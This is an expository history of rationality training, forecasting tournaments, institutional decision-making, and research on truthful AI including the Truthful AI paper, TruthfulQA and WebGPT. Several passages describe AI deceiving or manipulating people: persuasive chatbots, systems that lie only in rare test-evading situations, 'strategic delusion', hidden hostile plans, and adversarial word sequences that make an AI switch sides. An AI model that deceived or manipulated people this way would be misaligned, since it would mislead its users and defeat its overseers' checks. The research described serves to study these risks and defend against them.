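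A long-standing supporter, a lawyer who had attended a 2011 camp, objected that staff who cared most about AI and spent their time with others who did would be tempted to develop only reasoning methods that favoured their cause. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether they were succeeding. Progress on AI risk is hard for outsiders to judge, and the experts best placed to judge it might be the centre's own students, whereas people working on global warming can check the temperature. He had hoped for rationalist mayors and Olympians, but five years later he saw happier engineers who were perhaps 10% to 20% more productive, and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could measure.

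Defenders answered that a shared purpose would help people in AI safety trust one another and coordinate their plans. One credited the centre with some of the volunteers and leaders behind the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI, after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety research. This is a reasonable case that the centre had influence, though more through contacts and motivation than through better reasoning.

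Other commenters asked whether AI researchers needed rationality training, or would gain more from working with philosophers. One reply told a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a textbook on judgment and decision-making. Members guessed that a draft would take about two years, but then one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and none had finished in under seven years. The commenter argued that if an expert on overoptimistic planning could make that mistake, AI experts could reason badly too. Another reader thought the story hurt the centre's case, because anyone who could reliably cure this error could make a fortune teaching software companies.

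### What Salamon thought went wrong

In *Comment reply*, a 2022 post, Salamon wrote that the centre had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. Her main guess was that it had met many of the same obstacles as self-help movements. Staff kept or dropped classes largely based on whether they personally found them convincing, and paid too little attention to whether the classes led to lasting progress on outside problems. She also thought that small deceptions, of a kind most organisations practise, had made honest conversation at workshops harder.

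In 2013 the centre wanted to offer free and low-cost courses to a much wider public. When a reader later blamed it for failing to bring rationality to the masses, Salamon replied that this had never been a large part of its mission.

CFAR reported that in November 2025, after a long period with little public activity, it held its first mainline workshop since 2022. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, it asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to seem like the one official home of the subject. Its new classes put more weight on treating people as wholes and less on imposing techniques on them. A second pilot followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and Kingsley and pregreene (2026), in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for that autumn. Salamon now counts friendship among the workshops' main benefits,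 and says many guests told her they had made their first friends since college at the workshops. Keys's survey had found no significant change in social support, though a few lonely people could have gained a lot without significantly changing the average.

### From workshops to software

Later builders of AI tools took up many of the same skills. The US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, which began in 2011, tested calibration on a far larger scale, and developers now train AI systems to give probabilities and score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. An AI system can also do much of the work in double crux by questioning two people separately, listing what would change each one's mind and looking for a match, the step CFAR found hardest to teach. Some researchers in the 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning were working on this kind of help with disagreements.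 Salamon's earlier aim of teaching skills instead of opinions also resembles the second half of Forethought's definition, tools that improve their users' reasoning.

A reader who donated to the relaunched centre told Salamon that, from 2026 on, becoming more rational would probably mean people and AI working together. Training people still has the advantage that a student who learns to check an argument can do it without software, but it reaches people slowly. Nine workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 produced 196 completed first surveys, about 22 per workshop, and Keys had to wait a year to learn how those students were doing. A developer can test a change to a forecasting system on thousands of past questions in an afternoon and release it to every user the next day.

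## Forecasting and better institutional decisions, 2011–2025

The Center for Applied Rationality never ran a large controlled trial of its methods, but the US intelligence agencies funded something close to one. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they had wrongly told the government that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. As part of their response, they created a research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). From 2011 to 2015, IARPA held a forecasting tournament to find out how people could predict political events more accurately.

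Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, was already known for showing how badly experts forecast. For a 2005 book he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and found that they were overconfident and struggled to outperform simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the specialists had little reason to do their best, since there were no public winners and Tetlock had promised them anonymity. The tournament would show how well people forecast when they were trying to win.

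### What the tournament tested

Five university teams competed. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and scored each team's probabilities with the Brier rule. Each team could recruit and train forecasters and combine their answers however it liked. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

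The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of the first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. They were an unusual group, as 83% were men and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training.

The researchers gave randomly chosen volunteers a training module of about 45 minutes, which taught them to begin with a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. To forecast whether a particular president will fall from power this year, for example, they would first work out how often presidents in similar positions fall in a year, and only then consider the details. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, where they shared news and criticised one another's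 reasons. After the first year, the project named the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, *superforecasters* and put them in five teams of their own.

The scores below are for the second year. They use Brier's original formula, under which someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
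| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did only slightly better than chance. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last, when much of the uncertainty had gone. Teams and training each improved accuracy in both years. Over all four years, a lesson of under an hour improved scores by between 6% and 12%, a large gain for such brief training.

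The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because nobody assigned people to those teams at random. If their first-year success had been luck, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second year, and they did not. But they also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question as news came in, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Tetlock and colleagues listed as an open question how well the superforecasters would have done without the flattering name. This matters to an institution that wants to copy the result, since it may be easier to hire clever people than to get them to keep updating their forecasts.

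The project's biggest gain came from how it combined forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that better recruitment, training, and teams or markets each improved accuracy by about 10%, and that statistical methods added another 35% over a plain average. The best method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then usually moved the combined forecast further from 50%.

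Suppose three people each say that an event is 70% likely, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If all three have read the same newspaper article, the group knows no more than any one of them, and 70% is a sensible answer. If each has a different piece of evidence, the group has better grounds for confidence than any member does. The method therefore took the average odds *o* (a geometric mean) and raised them to a power *a*, which the researchers estimated from the data:

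*p* = *o*^*a* / (1 + *o*^*a*)

If *a* were 2, the odds would become 5.44 and the group's forecast would be 84%. With this method, 86.2% of the project's daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Its error was 60% lower than that of a simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone, and 40% lower than that of the other universities' teams.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reported average error scores from the last three years of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters, whose error was about half that of the untrained individuals. They also tested the intelligence agencies' seven-grade scale for expressing uncertainty, which runs from "remote" to "almost certainly". Rounding forecasts to those grades made untrained people's scores only 0.5% worse, but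 superforecasters' scores 6.1% worse. The superforecasters' finer distinctions therefore carried information that the agencies' scale would have lost.

Vague words had caused trouble before. In 1961 the US military chiefs thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote that it had "a fair chance", and President Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds.

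Most of the tournament's questions were short-term, staying open for 102 days on average, and even good methods could fail on any one of them. One question in 2011 asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. The benefits of training appeared only over many questions. Few questions about existential risks can be settled in time to learn from them, so a good record on elections and ceasefires is indirect evidence of skill at judging such risks.

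### Whether the forecasters beat the professionals

Supporters often said that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. The figure comes from a comparison with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange where officials traded points instead of money. A contract might pay one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, so a price of 0.60 meant traders thought a test was about 60% likely.

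Two forum users and their research consultancy re-examined the original study in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The project's best method for combining forecasts had done better than the officials' market, but researchers picked that method after the results were in, and it drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as the superforecasters. Volunteers trading in their own market did about as well as the officials, while a plain average of volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, conceded in *Comparing Superforecasting and the intelligence community* that its website had been imprecise and that it had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

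Comparing the officials' market with ordinary intelligence reports was no easier, because the reports seldom give numbers. Researchers asked five analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, doubted that this showed the market was more accurate. The five readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and better forecasters inferred more accurate probabilities from the reports, so the scores partly reflected the readers' own skill.

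### Why the agencies didn't use it

The officials' market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. By one official's estimate, analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports. IARPA's job is research, so it needed another agency to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market but later handed it back. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

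For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz asked 25 national security professionals what had gone wrong with the forecasting tools. Sixty percent blamed bureaucracy, since analysts gained nothing professionally by citing the forecasts and no office was responsible for them. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers weren't interested, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% said the tools were hard to use, and another 8% mentioned distrust of methods they could not follow. The researchers mostly approached people with some connection to forecasting, so the percentages may not hold across the agencies. Although these people were inclined to like the tools, they described them as marginal, and one analyst had assumed the forecasting participants were bored colleagues "who did not have an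 actual job".

Some of the objections were reasonable. One official said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance. Another said that readers could not interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market did not collect systematically. A less creditable explanation was that middle managers feared a system that would record their mistakes. Many thought a senior official could change everyone's incentives by asking for the forecasts. Sixty percent supported making analysts mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement, though others predicted that this would lead to box-ticking.

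### Institutions as an effective altruist cause

By then effective altruists had adopted the subject. In September 2017, 80,000 Hours released Jess Whittlestone's *Improving institutional decision-making*, a profile recommending work on the decisions of major institutions. Whittlestone warned that governments still made decisions in much the same way as those that failed in the two world wars, although the worst disasters they had to prevent were now several orders of magnitude larger. Whittlestone also argued that improving those decisions could help with every problem the institutions handled, including problems nobody had noticed yet. Both this argument and Bostrom's 2002 argument for technologies that make people smarter imply that better judgment is useful almost regardless of which danger comes first.

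The main example in 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017) was the invasion of Iraq. Intelligence officials had called it "highly probable" that the country had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers treated this as near certainty when it could have meant 70% or 80%. The announcement also mentioned another explanation, that the government had already decided to invade and this decision had shaped the intelligence. Numerical probabilities would help prevent the misreading, but leaders who have already made up their minds can ignore even accurate ones.

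The first meetup on improving institutional decisions took place at a London conference in 2019. At the end of 2020, Ian David Moss, Clayton and Green announced a working group to coordinate the field, which became the Effective Institutions Project, led by Moss. The three acknowledged that nobody had settled which interventions worked and that some people found the area fuzzy.

In a later version of its profile *Improving decision making in key institutions*, 80,000 Hours called the subject an umbrella term, which by then covered forecasting, corporate governance, voting reform and representation for future generations. It said that the people it consulted disagreed a great deal about what to concentrate on. It also asked why businesses had not already adopted better forecasting, since they would profit from good predictions. One possible reason was that US law often treated prediction markets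 as illegal gambling. 80,000 Hours noted too that forecasters had not yet shown they could reliably do much better than chance on complex questions more than a few years ahead.

### Vaintrob's criticism

In summer 2021 Lizka Vaintrob, a visiting fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was finishing a project on prediction markets. She wanted a way to judge how much good they would do, and became confused about the cause they were supposed to serve. She wrote *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (2021), signed Lizka V, to try to sort it out. The cause was popular at the time. According to the post, 45 of 442 people wrote it in as a priority in the movement's 2020 survey, which tied it for first place.

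Vaintrob divided the projects under this label into two kinds. *Value-oriented* projects try to bring an institution's aims closer to the general welfare, or help only institutions whose aims are already good. *Value-neutral* projects build tools that help any institution achieve whatever it wants, and most forecasting work is value-neutral. She thought value-oriented work usually had a clearer route to doing good. She argued that supporters of value-neutral work should explain step by step how it would help, instead of relying on the label.

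Forecasting helps a ministry plan vaccination, but it also helps a dictatorship's police anticipate protests. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions with good aims do 100 units of good a year and those with bad aims do 80 units of harm. A tool that makes all of them 10% more effective adds 10 units of good and 8 of harm, for a net gain of 2. If only the good institutions had the tool, the gain would be 10. If the bad institutions were doing 120 units of harm, giving everyone the tool would cause a net loss of 2.

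One reader compared making people better at decisions in general to speeding up economic growth or technological progress, which increases people's power to do harm as well as good. On that view, supporters of the cause had neglected differential progress, a principle their own movement had long applied to technology.

The usual replies were to choose carefully which institutions to help and to work on their aims as well as their competence. *Improving institutional decision making*, a framework for deciding which institutions to work with, warned against technical improvements that benefit an institution but harm the wider world. A reader added that such harm is hard to notice from inside an organisation, which learns fairly quickly whether a decision was good for itself but may never learn whether it was good for everyone else. Effective Thesis' *Improving Institutional Decision-making*,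 a guide for students choosing research topics, reports that the Effective Institutions Project judges decisions on both altruistic motive and technical competence.

Other readers questioned whether improving decisions could be separated from improving values. One described a large healthcare organisation whose official purpose is to make millions of patients healthier, but which in practice preys on them to enrich the people in charge. Making it serve its stated purpose would improve both its decisions and its values. Another, who had worked in government, had seen analysts compare options at length before a leader chose whichever one suited a friend or a party donor, so better analysis would not have changed the decision.

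There was also a case for value-neutral tools. Institutions with good aims might adopt them more readily than others, especially if altruists offered them. And if many catastrophes would be what Finnveden later called "unforced errors", even a selfish government would have reason to avoid them if it understood the danger better. This second argument is more convincing for nuclear accidents, which endanger the leaders who cause them, than for the concentration of power, which a leader may want.

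### From institutions to AI tools

For a few months in 2022, it looked as though a new funder would pay for experiments to settle many of these questions. In February the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, opened its first call for projects and said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. Its areas of interest included "epistemic institutions", meaning institutions that help people and decision-makers find the truth. The fund invited ideas on forecasting, prediction markets, news and academic publishing, which widened the subject from officials' decisions to the sources everyone relies on. It supported Manifold Markets, a site where people trade play money on future events.

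In November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants they had promised. FTX's new managers asked people who had received money to return it. Open Philanthropy, which later ran its own forecasting programme, was the main large funder left.

Language models were improving quickly by this time, and they offered a way around some of the obstacles in Washington. Volunteer forecasters take time to assemble and answer a fixed list of questions, while an AI system can answer whatever question an official has. It can also explain its reasoning in writing, which the prediction market did not do. Researchers soon began comparing AI forecasts with those of the best human forecasters. But software does not address the most common complaint in the interviews, that no office was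 responsible for the forecasts and no analyst gained by using them. Managers who fear a record of past mistakes may also fear it more if it is kept automatically.

Some of the people also moved to AI work. Whittlestone later worked on AI policy. Vaintrob joined Forethought, where she and Cotton-Barratt wrote the 2025 paper on AI tools for existential security. The paper's focus on tools that reduce risk fits the value-oriented approach Vaintrob had preferred in 2021.

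In June 2025, 80,000 Hours removed broad work on institutional decision-making from its list of the world's most pressing problems, along with other "meta" problems, to make the list simpler and clearer (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It also added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) appeared three months later, and 80,000 Hours now lists "AI-enhanced decision making" among its emerging priorities.

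The new profile makes a narrower proposal than Whittlestone's. It argues that people who start now may be able to get the most useful decision tools built and adopted sooner. Zershaaneh's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing it, *AI for societal decision making*, raised the possibility that this effort would add little because somebody would have built the same tools anyway. Companies have good reasons to sell forecasting to banks but weaker reasons to build a tool that helps two hostile governments reach an agreement, so work on the second kind of tool has a greater chance of making a difference.

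The profile also considers whether such work could speed up general AI development, and whether people with bad aims could use the tools. Vaintrob raised the second concern in 2021, and it is more serious for software, which anyone can copy, than for a training course inside one ministry. Qureshi's answer, similar to the advice to choose institutions carefully, is that builders should pick applications that do a lot of good for society and give little strategic advantage to anyone who might misuse them.

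## Truthful AI as public infrastructure, 2020–2022

In June 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast collection of human writing to predict the next word of a text. It could produce passable essays, advertisements and conversation, though it often got facts wrong. Wei Dai had already predicted systems that would find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. After GPT-3, several groups tried to work out how such systems would affect public reasoning, and whether rules about truthfulness could limit the damage.

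### Persuasion tools and epistemic security

In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, listed six kinds of tool that might get better at changing minds. Some already existed, such as software that tests political messages and algorithms that choose what people read. Chatbots might talk to the target directly, and "coaches" might study the target and tell a human persuader what to say next. The other two were drugs that make people suggestible and sequences of words that make an AI system switch sides, which an attacker could find by experimenting on a stolen copy of the system.

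Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve because they could learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. Earlier propagandists had to rely on slow and unclear signs of success. He also thought small gains would matter. If each reader passes a message on 10% more often, the tenth round of sharing reaches about 2.6 times as many people (1.1^10). He predicted fewer and stronger ideologies, because large movements would have the most money and data for building these tools. He thought two decades of widespread internet use gave little support to the hope that the truth would win if every side had the same software.

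However, he thought persuasion would improve gradually and defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that this was a more important problem than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Even a small decline worried him, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve problems, including the dangers of AI.

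Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, examined the same threat in a 2021 essay that drew heavily on Shulman's ideas. Barnes found mixed evidence that existing propaganda and advertising change minds, and thought evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. But friends and partners influence people a great deal, and propagandists haven't had time to befriend everyone. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours a day with each user. If users found it reliable when they could check its claims, they might trust it over their friends on matters they couldn't check.

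Barnes also explained why companies might build manipulative systems by accident. Like Wei Dai, Barnes thought success at persuasion was easier to measure than sound reasoning, and therefore easier to train. Barnes guessed that persuasive AI was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as misaligned AI. Barnes mainly hoped that people would adopt trustworthy assistants early, because once persuasive systems were common, whoever controlled them could take over any scheme for certifying honest ones. Researchers have since run large experiments on how far chatbots can shift opinions.

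*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) took a broader view than either essay. It called a society *epistemically secure* if it reliably averts threats to how people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's defence research laboratory jointly published the report in October 2020, when false claims about cures and face coverings were making it harder to respond to COVID-19.

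The researchers worked through six imagined crises with outside participants, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. Liars were one threat, but well-meaning people can also spread errors widely, and people with too much to read may miss an urgent warning. Close-knit groups reject unwelcome news, and technology makes it harder to judge a source. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists possible remedies, such as certifying responsible sources and fining information organisations that skip minimum fact-checking. The researchers warned that fixing one weakness might worsen another, so they wanted governments to map the whole system before intervening.

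Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), later argued that epistemic security deserved priority even if public reasoning was not getting much worse. In her view, a society needs more epistemic security as the dangers it faces become harder to handle, so a country that reasons as well as it did twenty years ago may still fall short. The idea remains current in Britain, where the think tank Demos ran new crisis workshops with a Turing Institute centre and released the results in January 2026.

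### Why rules about lying don't fit AI

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued that society should eventually hold what AI systems say to a stricter standard of truth than it applies to people. Six of the eight authors, including Evans, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Laws against false statements often require that the speaker meant to deceive, that the statement caused harm, or both. Suppose a shop uses software that writes advertisements and learns from the resulting sales. The owner asks only for more sales. The software tries many claims, and the ones that sell best happen to be false. The software may be poor at distinguishing true claims from false ones, and the owner may not have noticed the problem. A court might then find no intent to deceive, even though customers received false claims selected for their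 power to mislead.

Other restraints on lying are also weaker for AI. People who lie risk losing their friends and reputation, but a program has neither. A company that wants its staff to deceive customers must worry that an employee will tell a journalist, but a single program can mislead millions of people without any employee's help. Proving harm also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to trace what happened after each statement. Evans and colleagues therefore wanted a rule based on the statement itself, regardless of motive.

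"Truthful AI" (2021) also argued that a strict rule against false statements would be less of a burden for AI than for people. Developers can test a program before release and record its output afterwards, but doing the same to people would be intolerable surveillance. People also have a stronger claim to a right to say false things, since they may need to do so to protect their privacy or speak freely.

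### Truthful and honest

A system is *truthful* if what it states is true, and *honest* if it states only what it believes. For every statement *S*, the two strict definitions are:

- truthful: states(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*)
- honest: states(*S*) ⇒ believes(*S*)

In a call for research proposals the same year, Evans gave the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. If it says so, it is honest but not truthful. If it says the Earth is round to do better on a science quiz, it is truthful but not honest. A system that never says anything meets both definitions, so developers also have to aim for one that is knowledgeable and willing to answer.

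Evans and colleagues saw several problems with requiring AI to be honest rather than truthful, though honesty may seem the more natural demand. Nobody had a reliable way to tell what GPT-3 believed, or whether it believed anything. A developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system whose beliefs no one could identify. A large system may also have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know is false.

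The most unusual problem is *strategic delusion*. If training rewards a system both for saying a useful falsehood and for saying only what it believes, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A rule requiring truth closes this loophole, since a false statement breaks the rule even if the system believes it. The paper still favors including honesty tests in a wider standard, because if a system's statements always match its beliefs, its rare errors are less likely to be deliberately harmful.

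### Negligent suspected-falsehoods

A ban on all false statements would be impossible to apply, because evaluators don't always know what is true and a careful system can be wrong for good reasons. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed banning *negligent suspected-falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such.

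One of their examples is an AI system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the type called UVB. Evaluators would decide what a customer would take the claim to mean, and then how likely it was to be true. To judge negligence, they could put the same question to other AI sales systems. If almost all of those gave a more accurate answer or said they didn't know, the claim would count as negligent. Evaluators would not ask whether the system was capable of avoiding the error, because that would give companies a reason to use less capable ones.

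*Truthful AI* also suggested a numerical method. Human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems would each score a claim's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the claim would break the rule if both scores fell below some threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.5. If the evaluators give the claim about hats 0.1 and the benchmark systems give it 0.2, it fails. If the hat's manufacturer had supplied a convincing forged laboratory report that led the benchmark systems to give 0.9, the claim, though still false, would pass because no AI system could reasonably have known. If the shop had supplied the forgery, the shop would be responsible.

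The statement "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would count as negligent because it is overconfident about a question on which reasonable people disagree. A system could still say that minimum wage laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seemed flat to it, as long as it made clear that almost every scientist disagrees.

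The authors also suggested that bad falsehoods should count for far more than slight inaccuracies. They proposed scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* puts more weight on the worst claims. One definitely false claim scores 1 whatever the value of *a*. Four claims that are each 75% accurate score 0.25 each, or 1 in total, when *a* is 1. Their total falls to about 0.016 when *a* is 4, the value one of the authors later offered as a best guess.

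### Checks before and after release

Evans and colleagues proposed two kinds of check. *Certification* would test a system before release, and *adjudication* would judge its statements when somebody challenged them. They left open whether governments, companies or independent bodies should run these checks.

Certification requires extensive testing. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 answers, testers need several thousand answers just to estimate the rate, and the tests must resemble real conversations. A developer could also build a system that lies only in some rare situation, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests, or release a different system from the one that passed. Adjudication can catch what the tests missed because it examines real conversations, but it requires records of them. "Truthful AI" proposed cheap automatic checks for most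 complaints and thorough public investigations for a few.

They put a good deal of hope in follow-up questions, a method they called *truthfulness amplification*. A customer could ask the hat seller whether independent auditors would consider its last answer misleading. If the auditors had a public record of past judgments, a false "no" would be a clear violation, and a refusal to answer would be suspicious. This would help with misleading answers made up entirely of true statements, which the rule doesn't forbid. But it depends on users thinking to ask, and the people most at risk of deception may be the least likely to.

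### The case for acting early

The main benefit would be justified trust. People who can't distinguish true AI statements from false ones must either believe some falsehoods or ignore some truths. With a reliable standard, a scientist could use an AI literature review without checking every line, and a used-car buyer could rely on the seller's AI system for facts about the engine. Voters would have better information, and two parties who distrusted each other could use a truthful system to confirm the facts of a deal. Evans and colleagues suggested that the economic gains might reach tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030, a rough guess based on consultants' forecasts that AI would add $13 trillion to $15.7 trillion a year to the world economy.

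*Truthful AI* also suggested that truthfulness might help with alignment. Developers could ask a powerful system whether it would ever knowingly do something they would disapprove of if they understood it. A robustly truthful system that was hiding hostile plans could not deny having them. The paper acknowledged that this might be the hardest kind of truthfulness to produce, because people can't easily check a system's statements about itself.

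Some falsehoods are useful, including those in novels, undercover police work and white lies between friends. *Truthful AI* suggested that a system could announce that it was about to tell a story, refuse to discuss private matters, or operate under a narrow legal exception. The paper also acknowledged that greater trust would make the remaining errors more harmful, and recommended extra checks for important decisions.

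"Truthful AI" called for work to start in 2021 because few powerful groups yet had a stake in the rules for AI speech, and early rules might last for decades. It argued that competition probably wouldn't make AI truthful, since customers can't detect every falsehood and the public gains from trust don't go to the company that earned it. Corruption persists in many countries for similar reasons, although most customers would prefer honest firms. The European Union later adopted one rule that the paper had mentioned as possible support for its proposal. The EU's AI Act, still a draft in 2021, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, but it contains no general standard of truthfulness.

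### Who decides what is true

Political parties and governments would want to control any body that judged AI statements. Evans and colleagues brought up Orwell's Ministry of Truth themselves. Officials might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would then become precedents or training data for later AI systems. Even without bad intentions, an old consensus could become impossible to challenge. As protections, Evans and colleagues proposed letting AI systems state unpopular views with caveats, basing judgments on evidence instead of precedent, and having several evaluation bodies or decentralised ones, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets.

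Readers questioned these protections in October 2021, when the authors posted the paper online and took questions from the public. One reader thought the examples proved less than they seemed to, because people can soon find out whether open-source software works or a prediction came true, but no such test will settle what causes differences in outcomes between social groups. The reader added that Wikipedia and academia do handle questions like that, but both face widespread complaints of political bias. One author agreed that this distinction was useful, but thought that some academic fields still track the truth well on complex subjects.

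Another author answered that capture is a matter of degree, and that most questions people ask are about things like science, software or whether to rent a particular flat. The critic replied that a system trained by biased judges might no longer be trying to tell the truth at all, and could slant its answers wherever they mattered most to its controllers. Neither had evidence about how such a system would behave. The author's argument is stronger when the bias is accidental, since that probably leaves most answers unaffected, than when a government sets out to control the judges.

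Another objection was that evaluators can enforce only what their society accepts. With the same methods, a sixteenth-century society would have produced an AI that recommended leeches for fever. Allowing caveats helps, because a system that disagreed could still propose another treatment. The authors also said that people might choose among competing evaluation bodies. In reply, a reader predicted that each major ideology would end up with its own certified AI and that everyone else would have to tolerate some propaganda.

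The most concrete argument concerned fact-checkers. A reader compared two rulings by the American site PolitiFact. President Trump had said there were no guns "whatsoever" at the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and President Biden had said vaccinated people could not spread the coronavirus. Both claims had exceptions. The reader complained that PolitiFact took Trump literally and rated his claim false, but read Biden loosely and called his claim only an exaggeration. One of the authors thought that "whatsoever" justified a somewhat harsher rating, and that precise rules for ambiguous statements would leave less room for bias. The reader answered that "cannot" is the stronger claim because it means something is impossible. On fact-checking in general, the authors replied that critics should compare fact-checkers' whole track records with the alternatives, since any institution will make some bad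 calls.

Another commenter worried that official certificates might persuade the public to trust AI systems that followed the party line, whereas people would learn not to trust systems that talked obvious nonsense. The authors replied that people would trust AI anyway, because companies would have to make it fairly accurate to sell it, and that human charlatans attract devoted followers without any certificate. They also expected governments to regulate AI deception eventually, with or without careful thought. The commenter accepted most of this and judged that regulation inspired by the paper would plausibly be better than the alternative, though not very different from it.

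### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA*, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans released in September 2021, tested how truthful existing models were. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I don't know" counted. The researchers separately recorded whether each answer was informative.

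The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt telling it to be careful, answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% for people. GPT-3's false answers included claims that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, that humans typically use 10% of their brains, and that cold weather shows global warming is a hoax.

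Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model about 60 times smaller. A small model may give an empty or irrelevant answer, while a large one has learned to repeat common claims, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, so size had not made them worse at facts in general. For many of the questions, the researchers had tested drafts on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it answered correctly, which made the test especially hard for GPT-3. But this doesn't explain the 17% gap, which appeared in models from a different developer. The researchers concluded that changing the training goal would improve truthfulness more than building larger models.

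### Attempts to train truthful systems

In autumn 2021, Open Philanthropy made truthful and honest AI one of four topics in its call for alignment proposals. Evans wrote that section, with advice from Hilton, Cotton-Barratt, Shah and others. It invited work on definitions, tests and training methods. One suggested experiment was to train a model to translate German, Spanish and French, teach it to answer honestly about its German and Spanish, and then see whether it was also honest about its French. Whether honesty carries over in this way matters for advanced AI, because people will be able to check a system's answers on only some subjects. The section also suggested training models to state their confidence, for example by saying that an answer was 40% likely to be right.

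In December 2021, Hilton and others at OpenAI released WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. It first learned to imitate people who answered questions using the same text-based browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. It then learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. WebGPT quoted the pages it used so that raters could check its claims without doing the research themselves. Raters preferred its best answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the Reddit users' favourite answers 69% of the time.

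| System | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a careful prompt | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT | 75% | 54% |
| People | 94% | 87% |

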